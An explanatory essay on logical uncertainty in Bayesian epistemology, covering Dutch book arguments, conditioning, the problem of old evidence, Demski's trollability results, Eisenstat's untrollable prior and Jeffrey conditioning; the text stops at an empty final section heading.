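# Logical induction as an account of where probability updates come from

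## Probability, conditioning and uncertainty about mathematics

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016) while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It belongs to Bayesian epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies how strongly a person should believe a claim and how that strength should change. Most work in the field concerns evidence from the physical world, such as the toss of a coin. But mathematicians also grow more or less confident in unproved conjectures, often without observing anything new. Logical induction is an attempt to account for such changes with a theory of probability, and it bears on an older question about where changes in probability come from.

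### Probabilities as prices

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. They often interpret this number as a price. In an example from the philosopher Hájek, a ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and someone whose credence in heads is ½ values it at 50 cents. In general, a person with credence q in a claim considers q dollars a fair price for a $1 ticket on it, and would be equally willing to buy or sell at that price.

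This is an idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who is confident of a claim but rightly refuses even a cheap ticket on it because they loathe the anxiety of gambling. The price is best taken as a way of recording how strong a belief is.

The same entry describes an agent with credence 0.75 in a claim A and credence 0.30 in its denial. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so she spends $105 to get back $100 and is certain to lose $5. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee her a loss. If her two credences had summed to less than 1, say 0.6 and 0.3, a bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for $90 and been sure to collect $100.

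Three rules keep an agent out of this trouble:

- No credence is below 0.
- Every logical truth has credence 1.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate credences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorems that connect the rules to betting. If a set of prices breaks one of the rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. If the prices obey the rules, no set of bets does, at least when the kinds of bet are suitably restricted. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti used the word "coherent" for credences that are safe from Dutch books, and philosophers now commonly use it for credences that obey the rules.

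An important consequence for mathematics is that if A implies B, A cannot be more probable than B. B is true whenever A is, so P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability that B is true and A is not. An agent who breaks this rule by pricing A at 60 cents and B at 50 cents will buy the ticket on A and sell the ticket on B, which leaves her 10 cents down. If A is true, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If A is false, she collects nothing and owes a dollar if B is true.

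### Conditioning

Coherence concerns beliefs at a single moment. To connect beliefs at different moments, Bayesians start from conditional probability, the probability of a hypothesis H on the supposition that some evidence E is true. The ratio formula gives its value whenever P(E) is not zero:

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Suppose a conjuror owns one fair coin and one coin with heads on both sides. She picks one at random and tosses it. There are three possibilities, and a member of the audience might give them these credences:

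| Possibility | Before the toss | After learning "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Two-headed coin, heads | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Fair coin, heads | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Fair coin, tails | 0.25 | 0 |

Let H be the claim that the coin is two-headed and E the claim that it landed heads. Then P(H and E) is 0.50, P(E) is 0.75, and P(H|E) is 0.50/0.75, or two thirds. This conditional probability is part of the spectator's beliefs before the conjuror tosses the coin. One can also read it as the price she would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true, with a refund if the coin lands tails.

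The rule of conditioning is that an agent who learns E with certainty replaces P(H) with P(H|E). On seeing heads, the spectator therefore raises their credence in the two-headed coin from one half to two thirds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the procedure, the agent sets the probability of every possibility that E excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Here the factor is 4/3. The two remaining possibilities keep their two-to-one ratio, because "heads" is true in both and gives no reason to favour either.

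If the agent was already certain of E, no possibility drops out, the factor is 1, and her credences don't change. This case causes problems when the rule is applied to mathematics.

### Two ways of not knowing

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that the observer knows. She might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and she has not done the calculation. Her credence in a given output may be one half in both cases. She can't learn how the coin landed by thinking, so she has to look, but she can work out whether the digit is even if she has time and a method for computing π. Garrabrant and colleagues call the uncertainty about the coin empirical and the uncertainty about the digit logical.

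Logical uncertainty can have a good deal of structure. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) gives a probability of about one tenth to each possible value of the 10^100th digit of π, which nobody has the resources to compute. He does so although the digit is a fixed number and nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π. He also considers whether some very large number N is prime. Before trying any divisors, a mathematician can use the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, to estimate the probability as about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Suppose she started with a formula for N and then works out from it alone that N is odd. Since nearly all primes are odd, her probability should double to about 1 in 115.

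### Why coherence leaves no room for logical uncertainty

These look like sensible probabilities. None of them is coherent.

Garrabrant and colleagues argue that a coherent agent must give the correct probability, 0 or 1, to a claim about a digit of π, even if she has never calculated that digit. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A computer can calculate the digit, so if φ is true, it is provable in arithmetic. Then 1+1=2 implies φ, because no possibility consistent with arithmetic makes 1+1=2 true and φ false. A claim is never more probable than anything it implies, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its denial forces her credence in φ down to zero. Either way, she may not answer "10 per cent". Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, meaning that a coherent agent knows every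 logical consequence of what she believes.

Yuan explains the same fact through models, the mathematical structures in which a given set of axioms is true. If an agent is certain of the standard axioms of arithmetic, her credences are coherent exactly when probability can be spread over the models of those axioms so that her credence in each sentence equals the total probability of the models where it is true. A provable sentence is true in all of them, so it has probability 1, which means she cannot be unsure of a digit of π. She can still be unsure of sentences that the axioms do not settle, such as the statement that the axioms are consistent, and she can condition on that statement if she comes to accept it.

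The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books begins with a weaker version of the rules, in which only tautologies must have credence 1. A tautology here is a sentence whose truth depends only on the pattern of "and", "or" and "not", so a claim about π is not one. But a proof of φ uses finitely many axioms, and if the laws for "all" and "some" are counted among them, the sentence "if these axioms hold, then φ" is a tautology. The weaker rules therefore let an agent doubt φ only if the agent also doubts the axioms.

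The requirement is harsh when stated in terms of bets. Suppose an agent will buy or sell tickets on φ at 10 cents. A bookmaker who has run the calculation buys if φ is true, sells if φ is false, and cannot lose. A bookmaker who had peeked at a coin could also win every time, but his bets would have lost had the coin landed the other way. A digit of π could not have turned out differently, so the standard theory counts the agent's loss as a fault in her beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues, citing the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks.

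Being open to a Dutch book over a logical truth is probably not a fault. An agent with no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth could escape the Dutch book by guessing 0 or 1 and getting lucky, yet a credence of one half seems more reasonable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Some Bayesians reply that coherence is an ideal worth striving for even though no human attains it. That may be a fair defence of the ideal, but it is not much use to someone considering a claim about a digit she has not calculated, since the ideal credence is 0 or 1 and she does not know which.

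Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem at least as far back as the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) treated probability as the logic of degrees of belief. That view makes it hard to avoid the question of what to believe about unproved logical facts. Leonard Savage and Ian Hacking both took up the problem in 1967. One response, which Garrabrant and colleagues associate with Hacking among others, lets an agent ignore the constraint P(A) ≤ P(B) until someone has proved that A implies B. This permits logical uncertainty, but it does not tell the agent what her probabilities should be when she needs them, before there is a proof.

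### Where do updates come from?

Conditioning starts from a proposition that the agent has learned and does not cover how she learned it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides every such update into two stages. First the probability of the learned proposition, E, rises to 1 from some value between 0 and 1, and then the agent works out what follows for everything else. Only the second stage is an inference. In the conjuror's case, the ratio formula accounts for the rise of "two-headed" from one half to two thirds, but not for the rise of "heads" from three quarters to 1.

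In an imaginary dialogue in Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism*, a defender of conditioning objects that a rival theory has no fixed formula for updating, and demands "a constructive story for where my updates come from". The demand is reasonable, but conditioning itself only partly meets it.

The other gap concerns belief change through thought alone. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory of general relativity entailed the anomalous motion of Mercury's perihelion, the point of the planet's orbit closest to the Sun. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for at least fifty years. Einstein made no new observation, yet he rightly became more confident in his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to pose a dilemma. Read literally, conditioning applies only when new evidence arrives, so it does not cover Einstein's case, and it lets people change their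 credences on a whim when there is no new evidence. Bayesians usually rule this out by treating "no new evidence" as the learning of a logical truth. A logical truth excludes no possibility, so credences must stay as they are, which implies that Einstein was wrong to change his.

The natural repair is to say that Einstein learned that his theory entails the old data. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, worked through a similar case in the discussion below Yuan's article. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50 per cent sure that it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula was certain to pass this test. Suppose the person's earlier credence that the formula was wrong but would still pass was 0.1. Conditioning on the result then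 raises their credence in the formula to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent.

This is surely close to how a sensible person would reason. But it is a mathematical fact that the formula passes the test, so a coherent agent would have given it credence 1 from the start, and conditioning on it would have changed nothing. The calculation works only because the person began with a credence of 0.6 in something provable. If she had noticed the flat ring by herself, conditioning would not explain how she noticed it.

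Three views differ on what produces a rational change in probability, and what makes it rational, when the change does not simply follow from a proposition the agent already knows. On the conditioning view, which the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey called dogmatic probabilism, every rational change of belief is conditioning on something the agent has learned. Jeffrey's own position, radical probabilism, is that a rational change of belief need not start from any proposition learned with certainty. On Garrabrant and colleagues' view, an agent's probabilities are prices that she revises day by day as proofs come in. She reasons well if no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while taking limited risk.

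## The view that every update conditions on something learned

The conditioning view combines several assumptions, which Demski lists separately in *Radical Probabilism*:

1. A rational agent can have different beliefs at different times.
2. At any one time, her beliefs are coherent.
3. Her only reasons for changing them are observations, meaning propositions that she learns.
4. Once she has learned a proposition, she gives it probability 1.
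5. Learning E leaves her probabilities conditional on E as they were. Demski calls this condition rigidity.

Conditioning follows in a few steps. Let P stand for the agent's credences before she learns E, and P* for her credences afterwards. She is now certain of E, so P*(E) = 1. Since she is coherent and has no credence left over for possibilities in which E is false, P*(H) must equal P*(H|E). Rigidity says that P*(H|E) is the same number as P(H|E). So:

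P*(H) = P*(H|E) = P(H|E)

The assumption that only observations are reasons to change probabilities rules out every other kind of change, but this derivation does not use it.

In the conjuror's case, rigidity requires that a spectator who gave probability two thirds to the coin being two-headed if it landed heads still gives it that probability after seeing heads. This can seem too obvious to mention, but she violates it if seeing heads makes her think harder about how conjurors pick their coins and she decides that two thirds was too low. On the conditioning view, she has then made a mistake.

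### The Dutch book for conditioning

The main argument that she has made a mistake is a Dutch book with bets placed at different times. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973.

Take an agent with P(E) = 0.5 and P(H|E) = 0.6, so that her credence in "H and E" is 0.3. Conditioning would take her credence in H to 0.6 if she learned E, but she plans to move to 0.5 instead. A bookmaker who knows her plan can follow a recipe from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and begin by selling her three tickets:

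- For 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if H and E are both true.
- For 30 cents, a ticket that pays 60 cents if E is false.
- For 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if E is true.

All these prices are fair by her own credences. The two 30-cent tickets together amount to a bet on H that costs 60 cents, with a refund if E is false. If she learns E, she carries out her plan and now values a $1 ticket on H at 50 cents, so the bookmaker buys one from her at that price. Her gains and losses in dollars are:

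| | E false | E true, H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the three tickets | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Ticket on "H and E" | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Ticket against E | +0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ticket on E | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Sale of a ticket on H | no sale | +0.50 − 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

She buys H at 60 cents and sells it at 50. The small ticket on E spreads that loss, so she loses 5 cents whether E is true or false. If she had planned to move above 0.6, the bookmaker would have reversed every trade. Brian Skyrms later proved the converse, that no such strategy works against an agent who conditions.

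The argument works only if the agent learns E with certainty. Demski notes that if her experience only makes E more likely, the argument can at most support rigidity, which allows a more general rule called Jeffrey conditioning.

It also works only if the bookmaker knows in advance how she will update, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out. The bookmaker has to sell the 10-cent ticket on E before anyone knows whether E is true, and the 10 cents is the gap between 0.6 and the credence she plans to adopt. If he didn't know her plan, he wouldn't know how large to make the ticket or whether to buy or sell it. He can sometimes do without certainty about the plan by adding a side bet that he wins if she does not follow it, but she must still have a definite probability of departing from conditioning in a particular way.

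The knowledge requirement matters because people can make losing combinations of bets without being irrational. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* describes an agent with credence 0.6 in some claim who buys a $1 ticket on it for 60 cents. Evidence then lowers her credence to 0.4, and she buys a $1 ticket against the claim, again for 60 cents. She has paid $1.20 and will collect $1 whether or not the claim is true. She was not irrational, because the evidence might have gone the other way, and a bookmaker who knew no more than she did could not have counted on the loss.

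The Dutch book argument counts against *planning* to depart from conditioning, but not against departing from it. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, which defends the argument as applied to rules fixed in advance, grants that an agent who chooses new credences after learning the evidence is not open to a Dutch book, however she chooses them. Gallow grants the same about someone who picks her new credences at random. Picking credences at random is still a bad way to update, but the reason must be something other than vulnerability to a Dutch book.

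Gallow also requires that the propositions the agent might learn exclude one another, which matters for mathematics. Suppose a ball lies under one of three cups, and the agent gives each cup a credence of one third. Somebody is about to tell her, truthfully, either that the ball is not under the left cup or that it is not under the right one. If she conditions on whichever statement she hears, her credence in the middle cup will rise to one half either way. A bookmaker can then exploit her conditioning by buying a ticket on the middle cup from her now for 33 cents and selling it back to her later for 50, so that she loses 17 cents wherever the ball is.

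She can avoid the loss by conditioning on *being told* one thing rather than the other. If the speaker picks a statement at random whenever the ball is in the middle cup, her credence that it is there then stays at one third. On Gallow's reading, Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent's possible pieces of evidence would always be mutually exclusive. Less ideal agents have to pay attention to how their information reaches them.

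### Hidden observations

People often change their minds without being able to name anything they have learned. A defender of conditioning can reply that they did learn something, but it is hidden from view. Demski imagines a roommate who is certain of every sensory observation she makes and conditions on each one perfectly. Her friends see only the resulting opinions, which seem to them to drift. She can explain some of the larger shifts, such as how a hairball in the neighbour's flat put her off getting a cat, but nobody could keep track of every stimulus. Demski has heard this model called "Bayes-with-a-side-channel". Her friends can't write a formula for her updates, but they can still hold her to some standards. For example, she should not expect her credence to rise on average.

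This view is a plausible account of many hunches. A doctor with a bad feeling about a patient has probably noticed something, even if she can't say what.

The conditioning view is much less plausible for calculation. Suppose the roommate works out the 87,653rd digit of π in her head and gets a 7. If the hidden observation is that the digit is 7, a coherent agent was already certain of it, so conditioning on it changes nothing. If the hidden observation is instead that her brain produced a 7, she has learned something empirical. But a coherent agent already knows the digit, so she can learn from her brain's answer only whether her brain is working properly. The conditioning view can cover thought only if an agent can doubt a logical fact and then learn it.

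### Learning that a theory implies old evidence

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) proposed a solution to what he calls the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised. Scientists often support new theories with facts that everyone already knows. Einstein did so with Mercury's orbit, and Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's laws of planetary motion. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E supports a theory H only if P(H|E) is higher than P(H). But conditioning on what is already certain changes nothing, so P(H|E) = P(H) for any known E, and old evidence can never support a new theory.

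Garber separates two versions of the problem. In the first, a physicist who learned general relativity years ago does not become more confident each time somebody mentions the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, yet the anomaly is still good evidence for the theory. Garber thinks a counterfactual can probably handle this version, since the anomaly would raise her confidence if she did not already know about it. But the counterfactual does not explain the second version, in which Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915 although he already knew about the anomaly.

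On Garber's diagnosis, Einstein learned that his theory implied the anomaly. *The Problem of Old Evidence* reports that Jeffrey, who developed the proposal further, suggested renaming the difficulty "the problem of new explanation". The diagnosis also fits a case in which old evidence does not raise confidence in a theory. A scientist who builds a theory specifically to account for some fact knows from the start that the theory implies it, and the implication should not make her more confident in the theory.

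The difficulty with the cone formula arises here too. If "T implies E" is true, coherence seems to require the agent to be certain of it from the start. Garber responds by shrinking the language. He thinks of Bayesian theory as more like a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, than a scientific robot with a single language for all of science. The scientist enters "T implies E" as a single unit with no internal structure. Coherence then requires certainty only about combinations such as "either T implies E or it does not", and she may give "T implies E" any credence she likes.

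To make the unit behave like an implication, Garber adds one condition:

P(T and E and "T implies E") = P(T and "T implies E")

Under this condition, the agent gives no credence to the possibility that T is true and implies E while E is false. Garber proves that an agent can meet the condition without being logically omniscient. Even in a language with infinitely many sentences of the form "A implies B", some coherent assignment meets the condition and gives each of these sentences a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except those in which A is a tautology and B is a contradiction, which must get 0.

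Suppose Einstein starts with a credence of 0.25 in his theory. He thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it implies the anomaly if it is true, and a 0.2 chance if it is false. On finding that the implication holds, he conditions:

P(T | "T implies E") = (0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.5

His credence has doubled.

Garber compares this with a looser rule, under which someone who discovers that T implies E sets P(E|T) to 1 and then restores coherence however she can. The rule could raise her credence in T, lower it or leave it unchanged. It has no effect when E is old evidence, because she is certain of E and so P(E|T) is already 1.

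Garber's proposal improves on the view that Einstein should have left his credence unchanged, but it puts few constraints on the agent. If we swap the 0.6 and the 0.2, the same discovery cuts Einstein's credence to 0.1. Garber's condition permits this, since it holds automatically once E is certain. The condition also captures little of how implication works. An agent can satisfy it and be certain that A implies B and that B implies C, yet doubt that A implies C. Garber would presumably reply that a pocket calculator need not include all of logic. But a general account of mathematical belief needs credences for far more sentences, and some way to use the logical relations among them.

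### Conditioning on each theorem

An obvious extension is to assign a prior probability to every sentence of arithmetic and condition on each theorem when someone proves it. An agent can only use a computable prior, so the prior can't already give every theorem probability 1. It can still follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and the agent can learn the rest of mathematics from proofs.

Demski's essay *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that such an agent is easy to mislead. A prover who chooses which theorems to show her can push her credences around almost at will without ever telling her anything false. Demski calls this prover a troll. The simplest version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, has these hypotheses:

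- The agent's probabilities are computable.
- They are propositionally coherent, meaning that they obey the weaker rules of probability, on which only tautologies must have probability 1.
- They give no theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, probability zero.
- The agent conditions on each theorem that the prover shows her.

If the reasoner assigns a sentence x a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the prover can drive that probability as low or as high as he likes with a suitable sequence of theorems.

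To lower it, the prover looks for a theorem t that the agent would think no more than 50 per cent likely if x were true. He doesn't show her t. He shows her "if x, then t", which is also a theorem, because anything implies a truth. Suppose she starts at one half on x:

| Possibility | Before | After learning "if x, then t" |
|---|---|---|
| x and t | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| x and not t | 0.25 | 0 |
| not x | 0.50 | 0.67 |

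The theorem rules out one of the ways x could have been true and none of the ways it could have been false, so her odds on x fall by half, from 1:1 to 1:2. The prover then finds more theorems of the same kind, which take her odds to 1:4 and then 1:8. After ten such theorems, her credence in x is below one in a thousand. To raise it again, he finds theorems that rule out ways x could have been false.

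Mathematicians reason somewhat like this. Demski points out that a person may lose some confidence in the axiom of choice, an assumption about infinite sets, after learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, which is hard to believe.

The prover never runs out of suitable theorems. If he did, the agent would think every provable sentence more than 50 per cent likely given x, and so every refutable sentence less than 50 per cent likely. Computing her credences would then be a way to tell provable sentences from refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no computable test can do that.

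The prover's silence misleads the agent. If, in the table above, she also thought t 50 per cent likely if x were false, a proof of t itself would eliminate half the cases where x is true and half the cases where x is false, returning her credence in x to one half. Like the person with the three cups, she conditions on a true statement and ignores how it was chosen.

Demski shows that it doesn't help enough to condition instead on the fact that t is *provable*, which is closer to what the agent observes. The agent's probabilities must again be computable and give no theorem probability zero. They must also be coherent with GLS, a logic of provability that includes the principle that whatever is provable is true. The prover can then push the agent's credence in x as close to 0 as he likes if she is unsure whether x can be refuted, and as close to 1 as he likes if she is unsure whether x can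 be proved. Given any sequence of theorems that she is going to condition on, he can insert extra ones so that her credence in some sentence forever swings between values as close as he likes to 0 and 1.

The prover can manipulate the agent's beliefs both about sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute and about many that somebody eventually will, right up to the day they are settled. The problem therefore matters even if one doesn't care much about the first kind. It can also arise without a malicious prover, because an agent who searches for proofs by herself could happen to find them in a bad order.

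She might hope to protect herself by predicting which theorem comes next, since a theorem that she fully expects does not change her credences. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski sketches an argument that this fails as well. Suppose a prover works through all the theorems of arithmetic and presents each one, y, in the form "if x, then y", where x is a sentence that arithmetic does not settle. To keep her credence in x from approaching zero, the agent would have to give the entire infinite sequence of these statements a positive probability conditional on x. Together with x, the sequence yields every theorem of arithmetic. Someone who drew a theory at random according to her credences would therefore have a positive chance of drawing a complete and consistent theory that includes arithmetic, which is impossible if her credences are computable. The same prover thus defeats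 every agent of this type, including agents with far more computing power than he has.

Demski found all this concerning but "not yet totally damning", and later, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, called GLS-coherence a highly questionable choice of model for agents with limited powers.

### Eisenstat's prior

Demski had left open whether some other kind of information could save the agent, and Sam Eisenstat found that it could. Demski explained Eisenstat's solution in *An Untrollable Mathematician* and again, with drawings, in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018).

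Eisenstat's agent imagines that nature announces true sentences drawn at random. Each sentence S has a fixed positive chance μ(S) of coming up on each draw, and these chances sum to 1. If a drawn sentence contradicts the earlier ones in propositional logic, nature discards it and draws again. The agent's prior probability for S is the chance that S appears at some point in the infinite sequence. The agent can compute these probabilities to any accuracy.

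When a proof of S arrives as the nth piece of news, she conditions on the proposition "the nth sentence announced is S", and not just on S. This is the remedy from the case of the cups, and it means she doesn't satisfy the assumptions of Demski's theorem.

It also limits the prover. As long as the announcements so far leave both x and its denial open, either could come up on the next draw, so her credence in x cannot fall below μ(x) or rise above 1 − μ(not x). If μ(x) and μ(not x) are both 0.01, the prover can move her credence only between 1 and 99 per cent, whatever order he chooses.

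Her credences also converge, even on sentences that nobody ever decides. Some finite collection of sentences is so large that x or its denial will almost certainly come up in the lottery before anything outside the collection does. The sentences in it can be true or false in only finitely many combinations, so after some date the announcements rule out no more of them. A later theorem that connects x to a sentence outside the collection then hardly affects her credence in x. Her limiting credences depend only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order. If nature eventually announces every theorem of Peano arithmetic, her credences approach a fully coherent distribution over the complete theories that extend it.

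So conditioning on proofs need not go wrong in the way Demski feared, but the protection is weaker than it first appears. One reader of the illustrated version pointed out that only finitely many sentences can have a chance above any given threshold, because the chances sum to 1. For example, at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. For all but finitely many sentences, the limits are so close to 0 and 1 that a prover can still move the agent's credence across nearly the whole range before it settles. Checking for contradictions can also take a very long time, since the number of steps required by known methods grows exponentially.

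Eisenstat's agent also keeps expecting the next sentence to come from the same fixed lottery, even after a long run of theorems that all count against x. A person who watched a prover produce such a run might begin to suspect that the prover was choosing theorems for that purpose. Demski still regarded logical induction, whose probabilities are not exactly those of a Bayesian, as the gold standard for logical uncertainty.

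## The view that beliefs may change without a learned proposition

Demski's mathematician and Eisenstat's both change their minds only by conditioning. Jeffrey did not think a rational agent had to. Glymour had defined a Bayesian as someone who updates by conditioning, and Jeffrey replies in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that by this definition he is not one. He still requires a person's credences to be coherent at any one time, but drops certainty and rigidity as requirements on how they change.

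### Uncertain observations

Suppose someone sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80 per cent sure that it is red. A defender of conditioning will assume that she learned something else with certainty, and that conditioning on it brought her to 80 per cent. Demski imagines the defender trying to tell Jeffrey what this was. The defender first suggests that she learned she had looked at a cloth, but she might be wrong about that. He then suggests that she learned she had some experience, which is certain enough but gives her no reason to think the cloth red rather than green. Next he suggests the light that reached her retinas, and then the response of individual cells, but she has no detailed knowledge of either. The retina also sharpens contrast and colour before it passes anything on, and the optic nerve and the brain add noise, so nothing she is certain of explains her 80 per cent.

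Jeffrey takes an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener about to hear a recording of Shakespeare knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. When the voice begins, she becomes 90 per cent sure that it is Gielgud. Jeffrey grants that definite features of the sound prompted and justified this change. But she could not describe them in a sentence that she fully believes. The sentence would be immensely long, and she would not recognise it if somebody wrote it out. People recognise faces, handwriting and familiar foods in much the same way.

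The listener could try conditioning on everything she is newly certain of. Jeffrey answers that this usually leaves out too much. She may be newly certain that the record has started and that a man is reading, but she expected both whoever the reader was.

Jeffrey gives a case from his own life in the chapter *Decision*. He and his wife were walking on Broadway when they saw police, cameramen and a slight man with a moustache, who came over and shook hands. By the end they had no doubt that he was Mayor Dinkins of New York. The propositions Jeffrey could have stated were about people on Broadway, and he was not certain of those, since everyone involved might have been an actor.

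*Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) traces the view Jeffrey opposed to the philosopher C. I. Lewis, whose dictum was "No probability without certainty". Jeffrey replied in his essay *Radical Probabilism* that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots".

The best defence of conditioning is probably to draw a boundary around the part of the agent that does the updating. The agent can then condition on the proposition that a particular message arrived there, and allow for any errors on the way. An engineer could build a machine with a camera that works this way. Demski objects that the agent would need prior probabilities for all the faults in her own eyes and nerves, but he concedes that Jeffrey never showed how to do without a boundary. The examples show that a person can have good reason for a new credence without knowing of any proposition she has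 learned with certainty, though they do not prove that there is never such a proposition. If she doesn't know of one, she cannot follow the rule of conditioning.

### Jeffrey conditioning

The listener still has to bring her other beliefs into line with her new opinion about the reader. Let H be the claim that the reader, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Suppose she gives H probability 0.9 if the reader is Olivier, who was married to Leigh, and 0.1 if he is Gielgud. Before the record starts, her credence in H is 0.5. Nothing in the sound of the voice bears on either man's feelings, so the two conditional probabilities should stay as they are, and only the weights on them should change:

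P*(H) = P*(Olivier) × P(H|Olivier) + P*(Gielgud) × P(H|Gielgud)

With the new weights of 0.1 and 0.9, this comes to 0.09 + 0.09, or 0.18.

This rule is Jeffrey conditioning, which Jeffrey called probability kinematics. It gives a claim E a new probability and keeps the probabilities conditional on E and on not-E fixed. If the new probability of E is 1, the second term vanishes and the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. The rule also works with more than two possibilities, as long as they form a partition, meaning that they exclude one another and cover every case.

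Jeffrey proves that his rule is correct exactly when rigidity holds for every member of the partition. Like the derivation of conditioning from certainty and rigidity, the proof assumes only coherence at each moment, and it gives the agent no reason to keep her conditional probabilities fixed. If H were the claim that the reader had a cold, hearing a hoarse voice should change the probability of H given that the reader is Gielgud, so the formula above would be wrong.

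Other writers had shown that both rules change the agent's credences as little as possible, on certain measures of distance, given what the rules hold fixed. Jeffrey took this as evidence that the measures were good, rather than as an argument for the rules, because he thought coherence already settled when each rule was right.

### What coherence over time requires

Skyrms asks what can be said about belief change with as few assumptions as possible. He starts with a market where people can trade goods today at one set of prices and tomorrow at another. Suppose everyone knows that an orange will cost $1 tomorrow and that an apple will cost either $1 or $2. Today an apple costs $1 and an orange costs $3. A trader sells an orange for $3, promising to deliver it tomorrow, then buys two apples and keeps the remaining dollar. Tomorrow her apples will be worth at least $2 and the orange she owes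 will cost $1, so she is certain to make at least $2.

Such a trade is called arbitrage. If we draw each possible pair of prices for tomorrow as an arrow from the origin of a graph, the sums of positive multiples of these arrows fill a wedge, or in higher dimensions a convex cone. By a theorem from finance, arbitrage is possible exactly when today's prices lie outside the cone. In the example, an apple costs at least as much as an orange everywhere in the cone, but today it costs a third as much.

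Skyrms then replaces the fruit with $1 tickets on propositions, so that prices become credences. An agent avoids arbitrage only if her credences today lie in the cone generated by her possible credences for tomorrow. This requirement does not depend on any theory of how she will change her mind. If her credence in a claim rises from 0.5 today to 0.9 tomorrow, a bookmaker could have counted on a profit only if he knew beforehand that it would not fall.

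Even the ordinary laws of probability need a further assumption in this setting. Skyrms derives the addition rule by supposing that the truth will be known tomorrow and every ticket will pay $1 or nothing. He notes that an intuitionist, who does not assume that every proposition will eventually be settled, need not accept the rule. A person holding a ticket on a mathematical conjecture may also wait a very long time for a proof, and there may not be one.

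With more assumptions, the familiar rules return. Suppose the agent knows that she will get information tomorrow that bears only on p, and that the day after she will find out whether p is true. Today she gives q probability 0.9 if p is true and 0.2 if it is false, and she knows that on the last day she will give q whichever of these probabilities fits what she has learned about p. Suppose also that tomorrow her credence is 0.7 in both p and "p and q", although Jeffrey conditioning would give "p and q" only 0.63. A bookmaker then sells her a $1 ticket on "p and q" for 70 cents and buys from her, for 63 cents, a ticket that pays 90 cents if p is true. These trades leave her down 7 cents. She doesn't recover the loss, because if p turns out true she will sell her ticket back for the 90 cents she owes, and if p turns out false both tickets are worthless.

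What an agent must do therefore depends on what she can foresee:

- If she will learn a proposition with certainty and knows how she will respond, she has to condition on it, by the Dutch book argument that Lewis devised.
- If she will only become more or less sure of a proposition, and knows how she will adjust her other beliefs, she has to use Jeffrey conditioning.
- If she does not know how she will respond, almost any single change is permissible.

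The main exception is that she may not raise a credence from zero. With a credence of zero, she would give away tickets on the claim, and if her credence later rose, she would pay to get them back.

Demski illustrates the difference with two imagined surprises. A person may have decided in advance that if little green men landed in her garden, she would believe she was hallucinating. She probably has no such plan for a convincing proof that P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and would have to think about it. Demski calls a change of belief that does not satisfy rigidity a fluid update. Such changes interest him mainly because people reach better conclusions when they have longer to think.

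### Why the order of updates can matter

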